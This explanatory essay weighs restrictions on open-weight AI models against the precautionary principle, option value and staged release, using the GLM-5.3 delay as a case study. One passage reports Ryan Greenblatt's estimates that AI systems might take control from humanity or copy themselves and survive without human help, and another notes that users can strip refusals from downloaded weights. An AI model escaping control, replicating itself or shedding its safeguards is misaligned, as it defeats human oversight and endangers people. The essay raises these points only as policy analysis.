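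Chips are easier to control because they are physical and few companies make the most advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. These restrictions could slow the training of later open models and may make the largest models harder to run, but they cannot remove models that already exist. Chip controls also apply whether or not anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous, so they restrict harmless models along with harmful ones.

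The United States can act against foreign models by pressuring the companies at home that host or use them. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that there has been talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, making them unattractive to ordinary companies. A ban would not stop anyone who already had a copy and the hardware to run it.

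The FRONTIER Act has the same limit. A suspension order would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had independently downloaded the weights before the order could keep using them.

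## The precautionary principle and the risks of restriction

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for restricting something before anyone has proved it harmful. It covers a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm while the science is still uncertain. A forerunner appeared in German environmental policy in the 1970s, and the European Union's treaty makes the principle a basis of EU environmental policy. Most of the laws described above leave an open-weight model available when the evidence is inconclusive, and the principle could reverse that default. Critics reply that restriction also carries risks, so a rule against taking risks gives no reason to prefer restriction.

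### Weak and strong versions

In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle because it rules out only one reason for doing nothing. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies as long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty as the reason.

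The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to the organiser's account, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if some causes and effects were not fully established. They also agreed that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, which would be the releaser in the case of an open-weight model.

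The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: the harm feared, the level of knowledge required, and the remedy. Turner and Hartzell find all three vague in the Wingspread Statement. Any harm seems to qualify, however small, and nothing indicates how much evidence is needed before a worry counts as a threat. A "precautionary measure" might mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. For an AI model, these could mean, respectively, withholding the weights, removing dangerous material from the training data, stockpiling vaccines, or setting up a fund for victims. Two people could endorse the Wingspread Statement and still disagree about whether to publish a model.

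Making the precautionary principle more precise creates a new difficulty. A version that requires strong evidence of a threat excludes the uncertain cases the principle was meant for, while one that requires almost no evidence applies to nearly everything.

### The precautionary case against open frontier models

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology and want governments to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists. Adding a precautionary premise to their claims gives the following argument:

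1. Advanced AI could enable small groups to carry out attacks that kill enormous numbers of people.
2. In biology and critical infrastructure, attackers have the advantage over defenders.
3. Publishing a model's weights gives it to everyone, including terrorists, and nobody can undo this.
4. When a possible harm is catastrophic, people should take precautions without waiting for certainty that it will happen.
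5. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of models that could give such help, even if nobody can prove that someone would use them that way.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim about small groups by citing Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm with AI's help, and note that some models without biological safeguards already outperformed experts on virology tests.

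They think biology favours attackers because a pathogen copies itself and spreads while researchers are still looking for a cure. Power grids and water systems are vulnerable because their operators often cannot install a software fix for years, either because the system has to keep running or because the company that wrote the software has closed. A web browser such as Chrome is easier to defend because it receives frequent updates.

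This reasoning limits which restrictions the argument can justify. Hendrycks and colleagues think technology that favours defenders should spread widely, and propose restricting only models with particular dangerous abilities. Their main example is an international agreement against releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a similar position before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he questioned whether models that might help someone create a bioweapon should be open, but supported opening every model without such risks.

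The proposed agreement is much clearer than the Wingspread Statement. It specifies the harm (an engineered pandemic), what must be known (that the model has an expert's abilities), and the remedy (keeping the weights private). It leaves open whether that remedy would cause comparable harm.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible but obvious, since no rational society waits for certainty before it acts. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) criticizes a strong version, which requires regulation of even speculative threats to people or the environment, whatever the cost. He objects that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

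Nuclear power is one of his examples. A country might give it up to avoid a catastrophic accident, but if the country then burns more coal, it adds to air pollution and global warming. Both choices carry a possible risk to health, so the strong principle forbids both.

Manson made a related objection to what he called the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But God might instead punish people who believe for that reason, and any precaution might likewise lead to a catastrophe.

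Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they focus more on a new technology's harms than on its benefits. They also tend to assume that nature is safe and to forget the side effects of regulation. People judging open models might similarly treat a world in which a few companies control the best models as the safe starting point.

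People's psychological biases do not always lead them to favour restriction, though. Sunstein also notes that people worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Nobody has yet used an open model to start a pandemic, so people could just as easily worry too little about that risk.

### What restriction could cost

Restricting open models could give a few governments or companies too much power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI might establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They therefore oppose a monopoly and would let several responsible states have the most dangerous models. That would reduce the risk of domination by one state, but most people would still have to trust whoever had access. A permanent ban on powerful open models could add a good deal to the danger of concentrated power, while keeping a single model private adds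 little.

Restriction also makes users depend on their suppliers. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the American export order of June 2026, every customer lost access, whereas customers running a downloaded model could have kept using it. According to 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers it unsustainable for one company to decide how secure the world's vital infrastructure is.

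Defenders may become weaker if they cannot get the best models. Anthropic tried to avoid this by giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert wants more research on how much these defenders can fix before everyone else gets an equally capable model. If most serious flaws are in widely used software, a few well-chosen companies could repair them for everyone. The approach works less well if the flaws are in thousands of systems that small organisations built for themselves. Publishing the model would help some of those organisations find their own flaws, but it would also help attackers find the ones that nobody can repair quickly.

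Restricting open weights could also hinder safety research. Researchers with a model's weights can retrain it, remove its refusals and examine its internal calculations, which most hosted services do not allow. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes open source as key to progress on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It also predicts that attackers will eventually outpace defenders, because human bodies will remain vulnerable even if infrastructure does not. Companies could avoid much of the loss to research by giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models.

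The programmer who writes as antirez adds that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a leading company while it tests a new model. If so, governments should not focus only on open models. But the prediction is weak evidence against restricting open models, because such an accident could happen whether or not the company later publishes the weights.

None of these harms is certain, but under the version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks, a possible harm is enough to forbid an action. The government would therefore have to forbid restricting open-weight models as well as releasing them.

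### Gardiner's rule for catastrophes

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle based on a decision rule called *maximin*, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, publishing a model could lead to a net loss of 98, while keeping it private counted as zero. Maximin favours keeping it private, even if the chance that the model is dangerous is one in a million. But if restriction could lead to a loss of 100 through concentrated power, maximin would favour publication, however unlikely that loss was.

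A rule that ignores probabilities is clearly unsuitable for most decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the conditions under which Gardiner would use it:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- People care relatively little about gains beyond what the precaution guarantees.
- The alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes considered are realistic.

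The last condition prevents people from justifying a precaution with an invented disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster agrees that a catastrophe must be at least minimally plausible before it warrants precautions. The outcome the precaution guarantees must also be acceptable, or there would be little reason to settle for it.

Critics doubt that this narrow rule helps with difficult decisions. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), describes Gardiner's conditions as requiring a precaution that involves very little sacrifice and is sure to prevent the catastrophe. Almost any sensible decision rule would recommend such a precaution, so these easy cases do not show what to do when the precaution involves a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also uses examples from navigation to dispute Gardiner's claim to have captured what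 people ordinarily mean by precaution.

### Steel's test of consistency

Steel accepts that a precaution can cause harm, and his version of the principle accounts for this. He argues that a precaution should be proportional to how plausible and severe the threat is, and divides this requirement into two tests. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. Steel adds that people should not apply either test in a way that makes scientific uncertainty a reason for endless delay.

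He also explains why some simpler replies to Sunstein fail. Requiring more evidence of harm does not help if the harm from the precaution meets the same requirement. Looking only at the danger the precaution is meant to prevent hides its side effects. Some philosophers reply that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good, but this does not automatically favour regulation, which can also cause harm. A government that forbids the release of a model is responsible for the consequences, just as a developer that releases one is.

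### An engineered pandemic

If good evidence shows that a model could guide a novice through making a virus capable of causing a pandemic, a government might ban anyone from publishing the weights of models with this ability.

Much of Gardiner's test is easy to meet here. A pandemic is an unacceptable outcome, the evidence makes the threat realistic, and nobody can reliably estimate how many people would try to cause one. The condition about what people would give up is harder to meet. Most users will lose little if the developer can remove the dangerous virology and publish the rest, but much more if the developer has to withhold the whole model. The restriction also cannot guarantee safety if a developer in another country will soon publish a similar model, so Gardiner's rule most strongly supports a narrow restriction that all the leading developers follow.

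Steel's consistency test gives a similar result. The rule against publication would undermine itself only if equally good evidence showed that the restriction could cause a comparable catastrophe. Removing virology from one model is very unlikely to lead to a totalitarian state. Permanently banning all powerful open models is more likely to, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence from directly testing what a model can do. Sunstein's objection therefore fails against the narrow rule but has some force against a general ban.

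Sunstein himself would probably accept some restriction in such a case. In 2003 he wrote that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) goes further and defends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. One of his reasons is that officials may delay too long when the costs of acting are immediate and the benefits are far in the future.

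### Ordinary cybercrime

The principle is much less useful for ordinary cybercrime, such as online fraud and the theft of customer data, because Gardiner's conditions do not hold. These crimes can ruin a victim, but society recovers from them. Police and insurers also have records of past losses that can be used to estimate the risk. Many of the people who would lose access to the model under a restriction are defenders with a strong interest in using it.

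A strong rule also fails Steel's consistency test. Suppose a government forbids any release that might increase losses from cybercrime. Withholding a model might increase those losses too, because defenders would find fewer flaws in their software. If the rule were also applied to withholding, it would forbid both choices, as Sunstein predicts.

The government has to compare the harm a release would cause with the harm it would prevent. If a release would enable criminals to steal an extra $300 million but help defenders prevent $400 million in losses, withholding the model would leave people $100 million worse off. When the figures are uncertain, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

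An attack that disabled a power grid for months would be closer to the pandemic case. Hendrycks and colleagues note that hackers could burn out transformers that take years to replace. But grid operators might need a capable model to find the grid's weaknesses before attackers do, so a restriction could contribute to the disaster it was meant to prevent. A rule restricting such models would have to address that possibility, for example by giving operators access before anyone else.

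### Deaths from misuse and the value of safety research

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that withholding a model's weights may risk a larger catastrophe than the pandemic it is meant to prevent. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year, on average, than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

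Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.3 points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic.

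Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack. A reader objected that terrorists seldom choose the methods that would kill the most people. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but he thinks a few attempts would justify his low probabilities. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, used deaths between 1900 and 2023 to calculate an expected toll from epidemics and pandemics of about 2.4 million people a year. The deaths Greenblatt estimates would raise that by about 4 percent.

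At $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that open weights would add that much economic benefit over offering the same model as a hosted service. If these were the only effects, he would consider releasing the weights harmful.

However, Greenblatt is more worried about AI systems taking control from humanity. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30 percent and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of people on average, through a takeover or in other ways. Open models could reduce the danger by helping researchers outside AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from biological attacks.

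His conclusion requires only that open access reduce the larger risk very slightly. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open access causes 100,000 deaths, it has to reduce those expected deaths by only about 1 part in 16,000 to save as many people as it kills.

But nobody can measure such a small effect, or even be sure that it is a reduction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. If they raised the risk of takeover by 1 part in 16,000, the expected death toll would double to 200,000. He judges the overall effect to be beneficial but does not fully defend this judgement, which he says depends on difficult estimates of the value of the extra research and public awareness.

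The benefit to research may also be smaller than he assumes. In the comments on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a reader wrote that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models. The researchers had mostly worked with much smaller models, which developers could keep releasing even if they stopped releasing the largest ones. A reply pointed out that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger models over time.

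Greenblatt's argument is a serious problem for a precautionary rule that requires only a plausible threat. Publishing the model might lead to a pandemic, while withholding it might make an AI takeover more likely, so the rule forbids both. A rule that requires good evidence can still support restriction, because tests can show that a particular model helps people make pathogens, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that publishing it would help prevent a takeover. Both sides fear a catastrophe, but whether the precautionary principle supports restriction depends on how much evidence it requires.

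Greenblatt does not campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks that a company releasing such a model unilaterally would be acting aggressively towards everyone else. But he advises people mainly concerned about takeover not to campaign against release at this level of ability. He would rather they pressed companies to test their models honestly and keep their existing safety promises.

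Greenblatt also recommends less burdensome precautions. Removing virology from the training data might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three, which would still leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from these models, though not from later ones that could help design new weapons. Screening would also help against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all. By Steel's efficiency test, governments should prefer these less burdensome measures if they provide enough protection.

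Greenblatt's view applies only to models below a certain level of capability. He expects publication to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50 percent, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He wrote this in June 2025, and open models have become much more capable since then. He also says the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

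## Irreversibility as a reason to shift the burden

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published. Economists have shown that this asymmetry can justify waiting even when the expected benefits of publication exceed the expected harm. Their argument applies only if waiting brings useful information. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, it doesn't depend on the threat of catastrophe or an unusually cautious decision-maker.

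### The value of waiting

Two papers reached this result in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wild land. The owner can build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. An owner who builds whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs will build too often, because that comparison leaves out what the owner could learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for an owner who cares only about the average outcome.

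Claude Henry called the same result the "irreversibility effect" in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He counted a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduced the available choices for a long time, even if not forever. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

A small example shows how option value works for a model. Suppose the model will be useful for two periods of six months and brings a benefit of 1 in each. There is a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does harm of 60, whenever that happens. Publishing now is worth:

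2 − (0.02 × 60) = 0.8

The result is positive, so a simple cost-benefit sum favours publication. But suppose that six months of tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. A developer that waits gives up the first period's benefit, then publishes only if the model is safe. Waiting is worth:

(0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × 0) = 0.98

Waiting is better by 0.18 on average. If the model is safe, the delay causes a loss of 1, or 0.98 when weighted by the probability that the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the delay avoids a net loss of 58, or 1.16 when weighted by the probability that it is dangerous.

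The option to wait also lowers the probability of danger at which a developer should hold back. If the only choices are to publish now or never, publishing is better up to a probability of 2/60, or 3.3 percent. If the developer can wait and learn the truth from testing, publishing now is best only up to 1/59, or about 1.7 percent. Between those figures, publishing now is better than never publishing but worse than waiting.

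### Whether delay brings knowledge

Tests seldom settle the question. Suppose they give an answer only with probability *q*, and otherwise leave the developer knowing no more than before. Without an answer, the developer should keep the weights private, because only one period of benefit remains after the wait and publishing would be worth 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. Waiting is therefore worth 0.98*q*, which exceeds the 0.8 from publishing at once only if *q* is above about 0.82. A developer with a 70 percent chance of getting an answer in six months should publish at once.

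Someone who asks for a delay therefore needs to explain which tests will be run in that time and how likely they are to give an answer. Özcan and colleagues propose opening models only as far as developers have shown them to be safe. Option value supports this proposal if such evidence is likely to arrive. If no test could ever provide it, waiting indefinitely is worth nothing in the example, compared with 0.8 for publishing. A greater probability of danger could still justify keeping the model private, but because of the expected harm, not the value of waiting.

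Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. But some information about open models arrives only after publication, when thousands of people modify them and put them to unexpected uses. This weakens the case for waiting, although the information can help only with decisions about later models. A developer can learn some of it more safely by giving auditors the weights or by hosting the model as a service.

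Short delays are much easier to justify. If the developer in the example waits two weeks instead of six months, it loses only about 0.08 of the benefit. If the tests are inconclusive, it can still publish, with an average gain of about 0.72. Under these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if the tests have more than about a 7 percent chance of revealing whether the model is dangerous. This holds only if the developer would withhold a model that turned out to be dangerous.

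### Rival releases

Waiting loses much of its value if another developer will soon publish an equivalent model. Suppose a rival does so after six months, whatever the tests have found. The public then faces the same danger and has missed six months of benefits, so waiting is worth −0.2 on average instead of 0.98. In the example, immediate publication is the better choice if the chance of this happening is more than about 15 percent.

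The argument that a rival's model makes a delay pointless holds only if the two models are equivalent in the ability that causes concern. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a general intelligence index but was considerably better at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Kimi K3's existence was therefore a poor argument that delaying GLM-5.3 would achieve nothing.

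Developers may also publish model weights because they expect their competitors to, even if they would all have preferred a joint delay. A testing rule that covered all of them would remove this problem, which is one reason Amodei wants mandatory tests to be global.

### Irreversible effects of restriction

Sunstein applied option value to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option. He also recognised that the precaution may itself be irreversible, in which case option value can also count against it. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but a company that replaces its power stations to reduce emissions cannot recover the money it spends.

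A long restriction on open models could have lasting effects of this kind. Companies that publish models might fail or switch to selling closed ones. Customers might rebuild their software around a hosted service that is expensive to leave. If only American developers had to wait, they might permanently lose users to Chinese competitors. In the example, a lasting loss of more than 0.18, or 9 percent of the model's total benefit, would cancel the advantage of waiting six months.

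These effects are harder to establish than the loss of control over published weights. New companies can enter a market after a government lifts a restriction, though established ones may lobby to keep it in place. A two-week delay is very unlikely to entrench them, while a ban lasting several years might. Anyone proposing a restriction should therefore have to give stronger reasons the longer it would last, and a restriction with an expiry date is easier to defend than one without.

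### Unrecoverable weights and unrecoverable harm

People who call open release irreversible may mean that nobody can take back the weights or that nobody can repair the harm. The first is true of every popular open model. By 6 September 2026, the Hugging Face model card *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads, and other people had posted 37 compressed versions of the model and three fine-tuned ones. Some people download a model more than once, but no one could find and delete all those copies. The same would be true if GLM-5.3 were harmless, so the inability to take back weights is not enough to justify a restriction.

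Harm can be irreversible even when a model is closed. If someone used a closed model to start a pandemic, the deaths would be permanent even if the developer withdrew the model. Some harm from open models can be partly repaired. Banks can reimburse fraud victims, and once a software company fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against customers who have installed the update, however many copies of the model exist.

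The two kinds of irreversibility call for different precautions. Suppose the developer can also host the model for the first six months, with the same benefit and the same risk as publishing it. At the end of that time it learns the truth and either publishes the weights or withdraws the model. The value of hosting depends on whether a dangerous model does its harm gradually, at 30 per period, or all at once:

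| | Harm builds up gradually | Harm comes all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Test privately for six months, then decide | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Host for six months, then publish or withdraw | 1.38 | 0.78 |

When harm builds up gradually, hosting is the best choice because people benefit immediately and the developer can still prevent half the harm by withdrawing the model. When harm comes all at once, withdrawal is too late, so private testing is best. Most cybercrime is closer to gradual harm, while an engineered pandemic is closer to sudden harm. Hosting would do better in practice than in these figures because a company can block some misuse of a hosted model.

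The table also shows why evidence from a hosted service is more useful for some threats than for others. A few months of monitored use might reveal that criminals are trying to use a model to write malicious software, but it would be a reckless way to find out whether the model can help someone make a deadly virus.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to increasingly large groups before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small version in February but held back the largest, citing the danger of misuse such as fake news. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and published their own replica of the largest version. OpenAI published the original in November.

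*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, an updated report published with the release, described research on how convincing people found GPT-2's writing and how well software could detect it, so outsiders could read some of the evidence behind the decision. Because a copy of GPT-2 was already available, OpenAI spent the last few months before the release withholding something people could get elsewhere.

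The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends staged or restricted release for models in a "yellow zone", where the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, and suspending release for models in the "red zone". According to the framework, only the wider ecosystem can respond if a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone. Each stage therefore has to come early enough, and the developer has to be free enough of other commitments, that a bad result can stop the next stage.

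Staged release can be useful even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because it gives defenders time to prepare. In the example, a two-week delay loses about 0.08 in value, and the expected harm is 1.2. The delay is therefore worthwhile if defenders use it to reduce that harm by more than about 6 percent.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. It said the model's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. Selected security partners would test the model in controlled environments before access widened.

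Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, so Wagner was not a neutral observer.

The hosted model became available beyond the partners before the period ended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which appeared before the weights were released, listed prices for subscribers and programmers. It also reported that Z.ai had just published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

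Accounts differ on when the delay ended. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August. Z.ai may have put the files online before announcing them. The delay therefore lasted between 11 and 14 days.

#### What two weeks could reveal

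An earlier release shows how much outsiders can find out in such a short time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

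Anyone could read this useful evidence before the planned release of the weights, but the institutes called it preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single set of tasks. A fuller assessment took longer. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights on 16 June.

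Two weeks is therefore enough to measure some of a model's abilities, and perhaps to discover an obvious danger, but it is a short time for repairing software. Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. According to baeke.info (2026), Z.ai's public ledger listed 53 of these as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, with the details kept secret. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details. Many of the flaws were probably still unfixed when the weights came out, and other people could then use the same model to look for them.

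Z.ai could do little in that time to make the published model safer. It described refusal training and systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but it cannot enforce these safeguards on someone who runs the weights on their own computer. It also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can do so only on its own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model...* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

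#### What Z.ai published

When it released the weights, Z.ai said it had done two additional weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家. As of 6 September, the model card on Hugging Face did not report the results. It listed scores on coding and hacking tests and explained how Z.ai had run them, but it did not describe what the security partners had tried or found. The scores on two of the main hacking tests were the ones Z.ai had announced on 14 August, before the extra evaluation.

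The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* nevertheless presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and says that Z.ai published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Its source is Z.ai's post of 14 August, which can show what the company planned to do, but not what the evaluations found or whether they were thorough.

Z.ai had also announced the approximate release date before the evaluation was finished. It might still have withheld the model because of what the partners found, since companies often miss release dates they have announced. But the model card does not specify any result that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. If no result would have done so, the delay had no option value, and its only benefits were the time it gave defenders and whatever Z.ai learned for its next model.

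A staged release would be more convincing if the developer committed in advance to what result would stop it from publishing the weights. The developer could then publish the partners' findings with the weights, leaving out details that would help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for this restriction. They can still withdraw access, but the restriction also excludes the small security teams and volunteer programmers Z.ai wanted to reach.

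Z.ai attached one safety condition to the published GLM-5.3 model. The licence requires a security review of any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to offer the model to others as a service. Smaller companies can host it without a review, and attackers are unlikely to follow the licence.

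## When a lack of observed harm counts as evidence of safety

By 6 October 2026, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than five weeks, and nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. That day, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that people who predicted disaster from such models were probably mistaken. By the end of the month, he was asking whether he had been wrong. Whether he was depends partly on how much anyone could have learned about the model's risks from five weeks without a publicly traced attack.

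The more likely you were to see something if it was there, the more you learn from not seeing it. Someone who looks around a living room and sees no elephant can be sure there isn't one, but has learned very little about whether there are fleas. So a common reply to arguments like Lambert's, that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is false as a general rule. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used that phrase as the title of a 1995 note warning medical researchers that a trial may find no difference between two treatments only because it was too small.

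### The likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a published model is dangerous. If it is, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will notice its misuse and trace it to the model within a month. If it is safe, there will be nothing to notice. A quiet month is then 90 percent probable if the model is dangerous and certain if it is safe, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of safety. The probability that the model is dangerous becomes:

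(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.28

The quiet month should therefore lower the official's estimate only from 30 to 28 percent. Over a year, the chance of noticing harm might be 80 percent. The ratio would then be 5, and a quiet year would lower the estimate from 30 to about 8 percent.

| Chance that misuse of a dangerous model would have come to light | Probability of danger after silence, starting from 30 percent |
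|---|---|
| 10 percent | 28 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent |
| 80 percent | 8 percent |
| 95 percent | 2 percent |

In the earlier example with a benefit of 2 and a possible harm of 100, restriction was the better choice if the probability of danger was above 2 percent. If an official starts at 30 percent, having no reports of misuse could lower the estimate to 2 percent only if the official was almost certain to hear about any misuse.

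If the chance of noticing misuse were 10 percent every month, the chance of noticing it within a year would be only 72 percent. The 80 percent figure is based on the assumption that the monthly chance rises over time, because criminals have to learn a new tool and investigators have to finish their work. The first month after a release is therefore the least informative, though it is often when people argue most about whether the release was a mistake.

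Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after the release turns out to cause harm, so a lack of observed harm is mainly useful for decisions about later models. Those models are usually more capable, so the earlier model's record is weaker evidence about their safety than about its own.

### What has to happen before anyone sees the harm

The public learns that someone used a model in an attack only if the victim discovers the attack, an investigator works out which model the attackers used, and someone publishes the finding. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that criminals use a dangerous model in a serious attack within a month of its release, and each of the three later steps has a 50 percent chance of happening within that month. The chance that the public hears about the attack that month is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Even though criminals are very likely to misuse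 this model, there is a 90 percent chance that its first month passes without a publicly reported attack.

Identifying the model used in an attack is especially hard when the attacker runs downloaded weights, because the developer has no records to check. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin described such an attacker as having "zero visibility to any provider or defender" in Axios' article on GLM-5.2, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A lack of observed harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

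The attacks that investigators trace to AI may not be typical. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks weren't very good. This is better evidence than a lack of reported attacks because researchers had examined actual samples. But clumsy AI-written code may be easier to recognise than good code, which can pass for a human's work, so the samples may underrepresent good code. Companies and intelligence agencies may also know of attacks that they have not made public.

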